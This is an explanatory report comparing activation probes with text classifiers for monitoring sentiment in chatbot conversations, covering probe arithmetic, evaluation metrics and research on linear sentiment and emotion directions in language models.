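# Monitoring language models by their internal sentiment representations or by external text classifiers

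## Sentiment, activations, probes and text classifiers

Sentiment, also called polarity or valence, is how positive or negative a text is. Emotions such as joy, fear and anger are narrower categories. A sad message and an angry one are both negative, but a help desk would want to answer them differently. Companies that run chatbots have reasons to track sentiment in both users' messages and the chatbot's replies. A monitor does this automatically by scoring each text and, when the score crosses a threshold, taking a preset action such as logging the conversation, alerting a person or stopping the reply.

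The two main ways to get the score are a text classifier and an activation probe. A text classifier is a separate program that takes only the words as input. An activation probe is a small classifier that takes the numbers a language model computes internally while it processes those words. A probe can work for sentiment because models encode sentiment in a form that simple arithmetic can recover. Few researchers have compared the two methods on sentiment. Most direct comparisons concern harmful or high-stakes requests, so applying their results to sentiment requires some caution.

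### From a sentence to activations

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the tokens so far. A token is a word or a piece of a word. English tokens mostly match words, but tokens in other languages tend to be smaller. For example, in *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in the twelve-word German title of a paper by Einstein.

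The sentence "The film was not good" splits into five tokens. The model looks up each token in a table to get its embedding, which is a list of numbers. At this stage, the embedding of "good" is the same as it would be in a positive review.

The lists then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer does two things. Its attention step gives every token a weighted mix of information from that token and the ones before it, never from later ones. Its feedforward step transforms each token's list separately. Both steps add their result to the list instead of replacing it:

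h(after the layer) = h(before the layer) + attention output + feedforward output

Jurafsky and Martin call this running total the residual stream, which every component reads from and adds to. A token's activation at a given layer is what its stream contains after that layer.

Attention is the only step that moves information between tokens, so it determines what an activation can contain. In "The film was not good", the activation at "not" can reflect only "The film was not". At "good", attention can bring in the "not", so the activation can differ from that of a "good" meant as praise. Only activations at the last token can reflect the whole sentence, as *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) explains for a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation. In a model of that size, five tokens produce 160 activations, or about 655,000 numbers.

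After the last layer, the model multiplies the final token's activation by one more matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. After "The film was not good", a full stop or the word "enough" might have the highest probability. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Someone who only wants the text can ignore the activations computed along the way, but a probe uses them as input.

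### Directions and probes

Imagine a toy model whose activations have three numbers instead of thousands. Suppose that its activation at "good" in "The film was not good" is

a = (1.0, 2.0, 1.5)

A direction is a fixed list of the same length. This one points towards negative sentiment:

d = (0.6, 0, 0.8)

The dot product multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results:

a · d = (1.0 × 0.6) + (2.0 × 0) + (1.5 × 0.8) = 1.8

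Because d has length 1, this number is also the activation's projection onto d, or how far the activation extends in that direction. The second entry is the largest in the activation but contributes nothing to this number, so the probe does not use whatever that entry encodes.

To get a score between 0 and 1, the probe adds a constant called the bias, here −0.4, and applies the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z):

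σ(1.8 − 0.4) = σ(1.4) ≈ 0.80

The probe estimates an 80% probability that the text is negative. For "The film was good", the activation at "good" might be (−0.5, 2.1, −0.5). Its projection is −0.7 and its score is σ(−1.1), or about 0.25.

That is a complete linear probe, though real ones use much longer lists. Their direction and bias usually come from logistic regression, which adjusts them until the scores fit the labels on a set of training texts. Training the probe does not change the language model.

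Since a text has many tokens, the probe needs a way to get one score from many activations. Suppose the five tokens have projections of 0.0, 0.1, 0.0, 0.6 and 1.8. Their average is 0.5, which after the bias and the sigmoid becomes a score of 0.52, barely on the negative side. Using the last or the highest projection instead gives 0.80. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) uses the average in its basic linear probe. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) tests six methods, including averages with learned weights, on activations from layer 31 of the 80 in Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. The Gemini probes are meant to detect requests to help with cyberattacks, and the Llama probes conversations that could lead to serious harm, so neither paper's probes target sentiment.

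An accurate probe shows that a model's activations contain information about sentiment, but not that the model uses this information to produce its answer. Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* about the sentiment probes they trained on two small models from Alibaba's Qwen family.

### Classifiers that take only text

Text classifiers range from word lists with a few hundred lines of code to the largest language models. VADER, a long-standing word-list classifier, combines words' sentiment ratings with rules for context and returns a score from −1 to 1. Without such rules, a word-list classifier would call "The film was not good" positive, because the only obviously loaded word is "good". But these rules are brittle. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a rule that counts "love" as positive unless "don't" comes before it. If the rule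 checks only the word directly before "love", it wrongly counts "love" as positive in "I don't see how anyone could love this".

The next step up is to learn the weight of each word from labelled examples, usually with TF-IDF and logistic regression. TF-IDF multiplies term frequency, which is how often a term occurs in the text, by inverse document frequency, which is the logarithm of the total number of texts divided by the number that contain the term. This gives common words lower values. Suppose that "the" appears in all of 1,000 reviews, "good" in 200 and the pair "not good" in 20. Each occurs once in the example sentence, so their TF-IDF values are ln(1) = 0, ln(5) ≈ 1.6 and ln(50) ≈ 3.9. Logistic regression then learns a weight for every term and computes a weighted sum as a probe does, but from TF-IDF values instead of activations. It can learn a negative weight for "not good", but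 "not remotely good" will probably be too rare to get its own weight. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) uses a classifier of this type, with 10,000 words and word pairs, to check whether a concept can be detected from surface text alone, without a model's activations.

Sentence embeddings replace the word statistics with the output of a small neural network, which turns a whole text into one list of numbers and gives texts with similar meanings similar lists. A logistic regression then computes the sentiment score from these numbers. This is mathematically a probe, but the numbers come from a separate network that has no access to the monitored model.

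Fine-tuning an encoder adjusts the whole network for the task, not just the last set of weights. Encoders such as BERT and RoBERTa use context from both directions, so in "not good" their representation of "not" can take "good" into account. Ready-made versions exist for particular kinds of text. *Evaluating LLM Usage for Efficient and Explainable Numerical and Classified Implicit Sentiment* (2026) uses a RoBERTa fine-tuned on Twitter data, and *Evaluating Financial Sentiment in the Age of AI* (2026) tests several encoders fine-tuned on financial text, including FinBERT.

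Guard models are language models trained to moderate prompts and replies. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a family with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters that labels text as safe, controversial or unsafe. Guards of this kind do not score sentiment, but they appear often in this report because safety researchers tend to compare probes with them. Some guards also use the same calculation as a probe. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), for example, applies a linear layer to the final activations of a model with 0.8 billion parameters. It is still a text classifier because it uses its own activations and receives only text from the monitored model.

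The largest text classifiers are general-purpose language models given an instruction such as "Classify the sentiment of this text as positive or negative". They need no training examples. Kramár and colleagues take the verdict from the model's written response. Khan and colleagues instead compare the probabilities the model assigns to "positive" and "negative" as its next token. Comparing probabilities requires more access to the model, but it produces a graded score, which an operator needs to adjust the threshold.

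### When each monitor can give its score

A monitor can check the prompt, which is what the user sends, or the output, which is what the model writes in reply. The two can differ in sentiment; for example, models usually reply politely to furious complaints.

A text classifier can score a prompt before the model starts processing it, so the operator can hold the prompt back. A probe has to wait until the model has processed the prompt, a limitation that *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) cites in arguing for a standalone guard. For most purposes this delay hardly matters, because the probe's score is still ready before the first word of the reply. *COGNIT-Guard* also notes that a probe is tied to the internals of one model. This limitation is more serious, because a company that rents a closed model over the internet cannot attach a probe to it.

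A probe can update its score as a model generates each token, because every activation depends only on the text so far. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), from Ant Group, describes a safety monitor that relies on this property. Among text classifiers, a word list can keep a running tally, but an encoder that reads in both directions must either wait for the full text or start again on each longer fragment. A guard model that writes out its verdict has a similar problem. The first HaloGuard worked that way, and running it after every token of a reply would have multiplied the computation by the length of the label. *HaloGuard 2.0* uses a linear layer that gives a verdict for every partial reply in a single pass, and the streaming version of Qwen3Guard also scores token by token. Both probes and text classifiers can therefore score a reply as it is generated, but a guard requires running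 a second model alongside the first.

Scores on unfinished text can mislead. For example, "The film was not" may continue with "good" or with "just good but superb". *Predict, Don't React* (2026), which deals with harmful replies, therefore uses a debounced trigger, which a momentary spike in the score does not set off.

### Measuring a monitor

The table below shows ten short texts with scores from an imaginary monitor for negative sentiment. Two of the texts are the sentences from the worked example.

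| Text | Negative? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| I hated every minute. | yes | 0.95 |
| The film was not good. | yes | 0.80 |
| Not bad at all, really. | no | 0.70 |
| A dull, lifeless script. | yes | 0.65 |
| The battle scenes are brutal. | no | 0.55 |
| Two hours I won't get back. | yes | 0.40 |
| It opens on Friday. | no | 0.30 |
| The film was good. | no | 0.25 |
| Lovely music throughout. | no | 0.10 |
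| I loved it. | no | 0.05 |

Statisticians call the cases that a monitor should flag "positive", so here the positive cases are the texts with negative sentiment. Recall is the share of these texts that the monitor flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of the other texts that it flags. With a threshold of 0.5, the monitor flags the top five texts, which include three of the four negative ones (75% recall) and two of the other six (a 33% false-positive rate). Raising the threshold to 0.75 removes both false positives but cuts recall to 50%. Lowering it to 0.35 raises recall to 100% and, on these ten texts, adds no false positives.

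AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) describes the scores without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a random case the monitor should flag scores above a random case it should not. Four negative texts and six others make 24 pairs, and if the negative text scores higher in 21 of them, the AUROC is 21/24, or 0.875. Chance would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

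A monitor can have a good AUROC and still perform poorly at the threshold an operator would use. McKenzie and colleagues therefore also report recall at a false-positive rate of 1%. Ten texts are far too few to measure this, since one false alarm among six harmless texts gives a false-positive rate of 17%. Measuring a 1% rate takes at least hundreds of harmless examples.

Papers on text classifiers more often report F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of flagged texts that were flagged correctly. At the 0.5 threshold, precision is 3/5 and F1 is 2 × 0.6 × 0.75 / (0.6 + 0.75), or about 0.67. Macro-F1 is the average of F1 over all the classes. *NEPSEE* (2026) compares smaller and larger text classifiers on Nepali sentences with sentiment labels. With three classes, the best TF-IDF model reached a macro-F1 of 0.766 and the best fine-tuned encoder 0.877, while three commercial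 language models scored between 0.882 and 0.896 with no training data. Most of the improvement came from replacing TF-IDF with an encoder. This is only one dataset in one language, but it suggests that TF-IDF is a weak baseline for judging a probe.

Probes and text classifiers can be compared on four criteria. Accuracy is how well the scores separate texts that should be flagged from the rest, on the kind of text the monitor will be used on. Robustness to wording is whether the score stays about the same when a writer expresses the same sentiment in different words, by chance or to evade the monitor. Causal faithfulness is the degree to which the model itself uses what a probe measures when producing its output. Overhead includes computation, delay, and the work of labelling data and rebuilding the monitor when the model changes.

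## The evidence that language models encode sentiment linearly

In 2017, Alec Radford, Rafal Jozefowicz and Ilya Sutskever trained a neural network to generate reviews and found a single neuron, now known as the sentiment neuron, whose output tracked the sentiment of the text. The network predated the transformer, the layered design that today's language models share. A neuron's output is one number in a list, so reading it is the same as projecting the list onto a direction with a 1 in that position and 0 everywhere else. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2024) point out in *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* that the sentiment neuron was therefore already a linear encoding of sentiment.

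In a transformer, a useful direction usually combines many entries of the activation, because nothing confines each property to a single entry. A search for a single sentiment neuron could therefore fail even when the model has a sentiment direction.

### Finding the direction

Tigges and colleagues looked for such a direction in GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of small open models, and repeated parts of the work on Gemma, Qwen, StableLM and Mistral. They started with toy movie reviews that follow one template, such as "I thought this movie was perfect, I enjoyed it. Conclusion: This movie is". The adjective and verb are either both positive or both negative, and a model that detects the sentiment should continue with a matching word, like "great" or "terrible". Even very small models can do this without extra training.

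The researchers recorded the activation at each adjective and used five methods to turn these activations into a direction:

- Mean difference subtracts the average activation for negative adjectives from the average for positive ones.
- Logistic regression trains a linear probe and takes its weights.
- K-means sorts the activations into two clusters without using the labels, then takes the line between the cluster centres.
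- Principal component analysis (PCA), also without labels, finds the direction along which the activations vary most.
- Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for the direction that has the largest effect on the model's next word when its value changes.

Cosine similarity measures how closely the directions found by different methods agree. It is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. In the first layer of the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia, every pair of methods scored at least 0.70, and mean difference and logistic regression scored 0.999. A random direction scored below 0.02 against all of them. Agreement was weaker in StableLM-3B, where k-means and DAS scored only 0.30, and in Gemma-2B, where the lowest pair scored 0.46. The template makes the task easy for methods without labels, because few other differences between the adjectives are as consistent as sentiment.

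In a harder test, the researchers projected tokens from ordinary web text onto the directions and asked GPT-4 to label a sample of them as positive, negative or neutral in context. Among the most extreme 0.1% of tokens at each end, the directions matched GPT-4's labels 81% to 93% of the time in Gemma-2B, depending on the method, and 68% to 91% in StableLM-3B. Most tokens in between were neutral. In GPT-2, a direction that k-means found from 30 positive and 30 negative adjectives also gave sensible extreme values for nouns such as "joy" and "misery" and for medical terms such as "remission" and "migraine".

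### Swapping the sentiment of one text for another's

So far this is only correlation. To find out whether the model uses the direction, Tigges and colleagues relied on activation patching, which works as follows:

1. Write two prompts of the same length that differ only in the words that carry sentiment, such as "This movie was great" and "This movie was terrible".
2. Run the model on the "great" prompt and store its activations.
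3. Run the model on the "terrible" prompt, but at a chosen layer and token, put in the stored activation instead.
4. Let the remaining layers finish, and compare the output with that of an ordinary run.

If the output moves towards that of the "great" prompt, the replaced activation carried information that the model uses. But a whole activation carries much else besides sentiment. Directional patching therefore replaces only its projection onto the direction d:

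a(patched) = a(terrible) − [a(terrible) · d] d + [a(great) · d] d

In the toy example above, the activation at "terrible" is (1.0, 2.0, 1.5), the activation at "great" is (−0.5, 2.1, −0.5), and d is (0.6, 0, 0.8), which points towards negative sentiment. The projections onto d are 1.8 and −0.7, so patching subtracts 2.5 times d from the first activation and gives (−0.5, 2.0, −0.5). The middle entry doesn't change because d is zero there.

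The researchers measured the effect on the output using logits, the model's raw scores for each possible next token. They subtracted the average logit of the negative words from that of the positive words and counted a change in the sign of this difference as a flipped prediction.

They then applied the directions from the toy reviews to the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a collection of 10,662 one-sentence movie reviews in which people labelled the sentiment of every phrase. They kept the phrases from its test portion that the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia already classified correctly, which removed 17%. From the rest, they formed 460 pairs of equal length. The table gives the share of predictions that flipped, at whichever layer worked best.

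| Direction | Toy reviews | SST |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 100% | 53.5% |
| Logistic regression | 86.4% | 16.8% |
| K-means | 72.7% | 14.8% |
| Random | 0.0% | 0.6% |

A direction found from a few toy sentences thus changed the model's classification of more than half of the real phrases. DAS has an advantage because it is trained to produce this effect, and the researchers warn that it can overfit or push activations outside the range the model normally produces. Logistic regression is the method closest to an ordinary monitoring probe, and its direction flipped only about one phrase in six. That is far above the random control, but it suggests that a probe's direction may capture only part of what the model uses.

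The researchers also ran DAS with two and three directions instead of one. On SST, this lowered the share of flipped predictions to 49.0% with two directions and 39.4% with three. The extra dimensions fitted the toy data but did not carry over to SST, which suggests that the representation the two tasks share is close to one-dimensional.

### Negation, commas and names

Tigges and colleagues tested whether the sentiment direction accounts for negation or, like a word list, only records whether each word is pleasant. They used sentences such as "You never fail. Don't doubt it. I don't like you." In the smallest GPT-2 model, "fail" and "doubt" start on the negative side and "like" on the positive side, and all three switch sides after a few layers. Across 27 sentences of this kind, the projection of the negated word changed sign between the first and tenth layers in 96% to 100% of cases for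 directions found with k-means, DAS and logistic regression. The median change ranged from 69% to 107% of the original value.

The researchers traced part of the mechanism. One neuron in the model responds to "hesitate" when it follows a negation, as in "I would not hesitate". An attention head in an earlier layer passes information to "hesitate" from a "not" directly before it, but doesn't do this for "always". A probe on the earliest layers would capture little of this processing and could make the same mistakes as a classifier based on a word list.

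The model also stored sentiment at commas and full stops, which have none of their own. In another toy task, one character loves parties, another hates them, both receive an invitation, and the prompt ends with "Jack feels very". The model has to choose between "excited" and "nervous". Tigges and colleagues patched the value vectors, which hold the information that attention copies from each token, and froze the attention weights so that the model would still draw on each token to the same degree. Patching the phrases about parties reduced the logit difference between the two words by 38%, and patching only the commas and full stops reduced it by 37%. Patching everything reduced it by 75%, so about half of the effect passed through punctuation.

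The researchers call this the summarization motif. In the party stories, the model also gathers sentiment at the repeated name and at "feels", and in the movie reviews, at the word "movie" in the conclusion. The motif seems to matter more over longer distances. Patching the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of patching the phrases when there was no extra text between the preferences and the question, and 1.15 times the effect when 22 tokens of irrelevant text followed each preference. The relative effects of phrases and punctuation vary by model, and in Mistral-7B punctuation had a much larger effect.

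### Removing the direction

Ablation asks how well the model performs without the direction. For each activation r, Tigges and colleagues replaced the projection onto d with its average m over the dataset:

r(ablated) = r − (r · d) d + m d

Every text then has the same value along d, while everything at right angles to d stays as it was.

They ran this test on SST with the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia. They added "Review Sentiment:" to each review and checked whether the model gave "positive" or "negative" the higher probability. They kept only reviews that contained at least one comma and that the model classified correctly, with these answers among its ten most likely next tokens. Accuracy before ablation was therefore 100% by construction, and chance was 50%.

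| Ablated part | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% |
| Random directions, all tokens | over 99% |
| Sentiment direction, all tokens | 62% |
| Sentiment direction, commas only | 82% |
| Entire activation, commas only | 81% |

The drop to 62% removes 38 of the 50 points above chance, or 76%, the figure Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) gave in an earlier version of the paper, *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*. Ablating only the commas removes 18 points, nearly half as many. The last two rows are almost equal, so nearly all the useful information the model stored at commas for this task lay along one direction.

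The 62% covers only SST reviews that the model handled well, not those it was already unsure about or got wrong. The remaining 12 points above chance do not depend on this direction. A similar test on 2,000 longer reviews from the film site IMDB, which the model had also classified correctly, reduced accuracy to 57%.

### Layer by layer in Llama

Patching and ablation show that a direction affects the model's output, but a monitor's operator also needs to know how accurately a probe can score whole texts and which layer to probe. In *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too*, Di Palma, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) trained probes on every layer of three Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. They used three datasets of movie reviews labelled positive or negative, and a fourth, Emotion, of short texts labelled as joy, sadness, anger, fear, love or surprise. They tried twelve types of classifier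 and six ways of combining the tokens' activations.

Probes that used only the last token's activation classified sentiment as positive or negative with about 90% accuracy in the middle layers of all three models. Similarly, the sentiment directions that Tigges and colleagues found on toy data transferred best to SST near the middle of the network. Probes for the six emotions were most accurate in early layers, at around 70%.

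The choice of tokens mattered as much as the layer. The best results often came from joining the mean, maximum and minimum of each entry over all tokens into one list. With this method, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 96.05% on SST-2, a two-class version of SST, at layer 3 and 95.99% at layer 14, so the middle layers are not always best. The table compares this model's probes with two text classifiers: the same Llama model given a plain instruction, and a fine-tuned DeBERTa encoder with 418 million parameters.

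| Accuracy (%) | SST-2 | IMDB | Rotten Tomatoes | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best probe | 96.1 | 95.8 | 92.0 | 86.9 |
| Best probe on the last token | 95.3 | 92.7 | 91.8 | 68.9 |
| Llama with an instruction | 93.4 | 94.6 | 90.2 | 44.6 |
| Fine-tuned DeBERTa | 96.0 | 95.3 | 86.7 | 87.7 |

Linear classifiers gave the best result on two of the four datasets, SST-2 and Emotion, and came close on the others, which supports a linear encoding of sentiment. The figures for the best probes are probably slightly too high, because Di Palma and colleagues chose those probes from many combinations by their accuracy on the test data.

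The Emotion result is also somewhat suspect, because the best probe used activations from just after the first layer, where the model has combined information across words only once. The probe may therefore depend largely on individual words such as "impatient", which a TF-IDF classifier could also pick up. The weak last-token result also suggests this, since information from the rest of the sentence has had little opportunity to reach the last token by that layer.

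Di Palma and colleagues also removed all the layers after the one the probe uses, which turns Llama into a smaller standalone classifier. For SST-2, this left 3.5 billion of the 8 billion parameters. The smaller size does not help someone monitoring a working chatbot, because the chatbot needs all its layers to write the reply.

### Tone and audience

In *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested whether a single direction captures sentiment across different tones and audiences. They had GPT-4o describe 221 events, such as a restaurant changing the time of a reservation. Each event has a good and a bad outcome, and each outcome is written in eight styles, four for different tones (including formal and casual) and four for different audiences (including specialists and children), for a total of 3,536 texts.

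Du and colleagues computed a shared sentiment direction by subtracting the activation of the negative text from that of the positive text for each event and style, then averaging the differences. On events not used to compute it, the average difference for a tone or audience had a median cosine similarity of 0.953 to 0.975 with the shared direction, across Llama, Mistral and Gemma models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. But for individual pairs of texts, the direction accounted for only 17% to 30% of the squared length of the difference.

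A small example shows how these apparently contradictory numbers are compatible. Suppose the positive text's representation minus the negative text's is (1, 2) for one event and (1, −2) for another. Their average, (1, 0), defines the shared direction. This direction accounts for only 1/5 of each difference's squared length, and removing it leaves 2/√5, or 89%, of the length. Yet both differences have a value of +1 along the shared direction, so it ranks the positive text above the negative one for both events. A large remainder is therefore no reason to reject a one-direction probe for polarity.

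The remainder contains some information about a text pair's tone and audience. Du and colleagues could identify both from it better than in versions of the data with shuffled labels. Two dimensions captured at least 90% of the variation among the average remainders for the four tones, and the same was true of the four audiences. When they erased the tone or audience dimensions, their measures of this structure fell to 46–64% of the original values, while erasing random dimensions had almost no effect.

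Du and colleagues also added tone directions to Llama's activations as it wrote. A blinded GPT-4o judge chose the steered text as the better match for the target tone in 92.8% of comparisons, and 98.7% of the steered texts kept the requested positive or negative outcome. This suggests that tone and polarity are at least partly separable in the model, so a monitoring probe trained only on blunt complaints might detect bluntness along with negativity. Du and colleagues did not test this, and nearly all their texts came from one language model, so real customers' writing may vary in other ways.

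### The geometry of emotions

Psychologists often use a second scale alongside polarity, called arousal, which runs from calm to excited. Fear and sadness are both negative, but fear is higher in arousal. Several groups have looked for both scales in language models.

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) computed vectors for 171 emotion words in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 by averaging the model's activations over stories about each emotion. They then applied PCA to the vectors. The first principal component explained 26% of the variance and ran from fear and panic to joy and optimism. The second explained 15% and roughly followed arousal. For 45 emotions that people had rated in an earlier study, positions on the first component correlated with the valence ratings at 0.81, and positions on the second correlated with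 the arousal ratings at 0.66. The researchers do not find this structure surprising and expect that a simple text-embedding model might produce a similar one.

Findings about how the vectors behave within a conversation are more useful for monitoring. As in GPT-2, negation affects the vectors only after several layers. In early layers, the vector for an emotion is similarly active whether someone is "feeling" or "not feeling" it, but by late layers its activity in the negated case falls close to zero. When a text describes one calm person and one angry person and later mentions one of them again, that person's emotion reappears in the later layers. Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that the vectors track whichever emotion is relevant at the current token, rather than keeping a lasting record of anyone's mood. A probe's average over a whole conversation could therefore mix the user's emotions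 with those of the chatbot and of people they discuss. Adding the vectors to Claude's activations also changes its behaviour, which a later section covers.

Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025), in *Emotions Where Art Thou*, extracted the main axes of variation from the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 and Ministral. The inputs were neutral sentences that a model had rewritten to express different emotions. In Llama, the first axis again resembled valence, and the next three looked like dominance (how much control a person has), a tendency to approach or avoid things, and arousal. The order of the emotions along the first three axes was similar from layer to layer, with average rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.87.

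Reichman and colleagues then used eight datasets of human writing, including Reddit comments, headlines and German plays from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. The average activation for each emotion pointed in much the same direction as its average in synthetic text, with cosine similarities of 0.83 to 0.94. But linear probes in the shared space had an average accuracy of only 39% to 47%, which is above chance but far too low for an operator who needs to know whether a particular message expresses anger or fear. Averages over many texts can align closely even when the activations for individual texts with different emotions overlap a great deal.

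The researchers call their emotion space low-dimensional, although they use 40 to 50 of its dimensions. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (Choi and Weber, 2026) reached a different conclusion using English Reddit comments. Choi and Weber trained a separate classifier for each pair of emotions and treated its accuracy as the distance between the two. In Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, positive and negative emotions formed the two arms of a V, with neutral near the point. One would expect this shape if strong emotions of either kind are also high in arousal. The match between the layout and human ratings of valence and arousal was significant in 36 of Gemma's 42 layers and 17 of Mistral's 32.

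But these two dimensions accounted for only a small part of the structure. By one measure, Gemma's 20 emotions were spread over about 17 dimensions. This is probably partly due to how distance was measured. Gemma's classifiers averaged over 90% accuracy, so most emotions were about equally far apart, and 20 equally distant points need 19 dimensions. Averaging over synthetic text, as Reichman and colleagues did, brings out what the emotions have in common. Choi and Weber also found some curvature, consistent with the V shape, but not enough to make linear methods ineffective.

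Both results are compatible with the figures for Claude, where valence and arousal together account for 41% of the variation and finer distinctions account for the rest. A probe that has to tell 20 emotions apart should use more than two directions, though one is enough for valence.

### Political perspective

Researchers have also reported linear directions for truth, refusal, persona and other properties. Political perspective is a useful comparison because, like sentiment, it ranges between two poles and depends on who is speaking.

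In *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) prompted three 7-billion-parameter chat models to write as various US lawmakers. They trained linear probes on the outputs of individual attention heads to predict each lawmaker's DW-NOMINATE score, a standard measure of political ideology. The most predictive heads were mainly in the middle layers. Without further training, the same probes predicted the political slant of news outlets when the models wrote in the style of those outlets. They also shifted the activations of these heads along the probes' directions, which moved the models' writing towards a more liberal or conservative stance.

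The probe's transfer to news outlets is stronger evidence than accuracy on more lawmakers would have been, because a probe that had only learned politicians' names would have failed on the outlets. A comparable test for a sentiment probe is to train it on film reviews and apply it to customer complaints. In a counterpart to the work on tone, Hu, Yang and colleagues argue in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* that a single political axis can mix up separate concepts, and they use several dimensions instead.

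### What "linear" means, and where it has support

An encoding is linear if a weighted sum of the activations can recover the property. A linear encoding of sentiment may use more than one direction, and it may represent positive and negative sentiment as two ends of one scale or as two separate features. Tigges and colleagues also found a direction for emotionally loaded words, whether positive or negative. If x is that direction and y is the sentiment direction, then x + y represents positive sentiment and x − y represents negative sentiment, and these two directions span the same plane as x and y.

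A linear encoding of sentiment also doesn't show whether that encoding affects the model's output. Only interventions such as patching and ablation can test this, and most of the studies above applied them to something narrower than overall sentiment or different from it.

| Study | Models | Languages | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tigges and colleagues | Six families, 85 million to about 7 billion parameters | English, some French | Patching and ablation of sentiment |
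| Di Palma and colleagues | Llama, 1 to 8 billion | English | Probes for sentiment and six emotions |
| Du and colleagues | Llama, Mistral and Gemma, 7 to 8 billion | English | Shared direction, erasure and steering of tone |
| Reichman and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2, Ministral | English and five others | Geometry, probes and steering of emotion |
| Choi and Weber | Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-70B | English | Geometry of emotions |
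| Sofroniew and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5, size undisclosed | Mainly English | Geometry and steering of emotion |

The evidence from larger models is thus about emotions rather than general sentiment. The ablation that reduced accuracy to 62% used a model with 2.8 billion parameters. A later section describes a matched ablation in Qwen, but nobody in these studies removed a general sentiment direction from a model as large as Llama-3-70B. The similar geometry in that model and in Claude makes it likely that larger models have such a direction too, but it does not show how much they depend on it.

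There is less evidence for languages other than English. Tigges and colleagues saw only hints that the direction they found in English worked in French, and the model they tested had little ability in French. Besides English, Reichman and colleagues used datasets in Spanish, German, Hindi, Italian and French, and found somewhat more distortion for Hindi and the old German plays. *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures* (2025) reports that valence and arousal underlie a model's emotion space in Chinese as well as English. Di Palma and colleagues, who report the highest accuracies for sentiment, tested only English and used no data from finance or health care.

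## Choosing what to detect and building an activation probe

A probe's designer must first decide whose sentiment it should detect. Suppose a bank's customer writes "You charged me twice again and I'm furious", and the chatbot replies "I'm so sorry, let me fix that." A monitor could measure the tone of the text the model reads (furious), the tone of the text it writes (apologetic), or an emotion concept that is active in the model while it computes its reply. The choice determines what the labels describe, which tokens the probe uses and when the score is available.

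| Target | What the labels describe | Tokens to use | When the score is ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input tone | How the user's message sounds | The user's message | Before the reply starts |
| Output tone | How the reply sounds | The reply, or the token just before it | During the reply, or just before it as a forecast |
| Active emotion concept | Which emotion the model represents as it chooses an action | The model's reasoning before the action | Before the action |

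People can label tone by reading the text, so a text classifier can compete with a probe on the first two rows. An emotion concept, however, may be active in the model without ever showing in the text. Sofroniew and colleagues describe a coding session in which the "desperate" vector rose when Claude wrote in its reasoning that it had used 501,000 tokens and still had tasks left. To find the direction for such a concept, a builder needs to use other texts in which the emotion is explicit, then check the probe's scores against the model's behaviour.

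### Whose emotion a token carries

Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight prompts in which the user's emotion differs from the one a good reply would express, such as a complaint that the last answer was useless. They measured the emotion vectors at the full stop near the end of the user's message, at the colon after "Assistant", and over the first 20 tokens of the reply. Values in the reply correlated at 0.87 with those at the colon, but at only 0.59 with those at the full stop. A probe at the colon can therefore predict the reply's tone before the model writes it, though eight prompts are too few to show how reliably.

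The researchers also generated dialogues, choosing the human's and the AI's emotions independently. The model had one set of directions for the current speaker's emotion and another, nearly at right angles to the first, for the other party's emotion. Both sets worked the same way for the human and the AI. A probe trained on users' messages and then run over whole conversations will therefore score the chatbot's emotion once the reply begins. Tracking the user's emotion during the reply requires a separate probe, trained on the chatbot's tokens with the user's emotion as the label.

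An emotion vector may not measure tone, even on the user's own tokens. In one test prompt, a user feels "really great" after taking some Tylenol, a painkiller, and asks for more. When the researchers raised the dose from 1,000 mg to a life-threatening 8,000 mg, activation of the "terrified" vector rose in the later layers, although the message was just as cheerful. To measure how customers sound, it is better to train a probe on labels for tone than to reuse a vector for fear.

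### Collecting contrasting texts

A probe can pick up any difference between the two groups of training texts. If all the complaints concern billing and all the praise concerns delivery, the probe may detect billing rather than sentiment. Pairs that differ only in the target property prevent this. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, paired most user messages with two replies, one harmful and one harmless, so that a probe that only recognised the topic would score at chance. For sentiment, Du and colleagues' events, each with a good and a bad outcome, would serve the same purpose.

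Telltale words cause a similar problem. When McKenzie and colleagues asked GPT-4o directly for high-stakes and low-stakes messages, the results relied too much on particular words, so they switched to generating situations first, then messages about each situation in various tones, lengths and languages. They also trained a classifier on word counts alone and removed examples dominated by giveaway words such as "minor" or "trivial".

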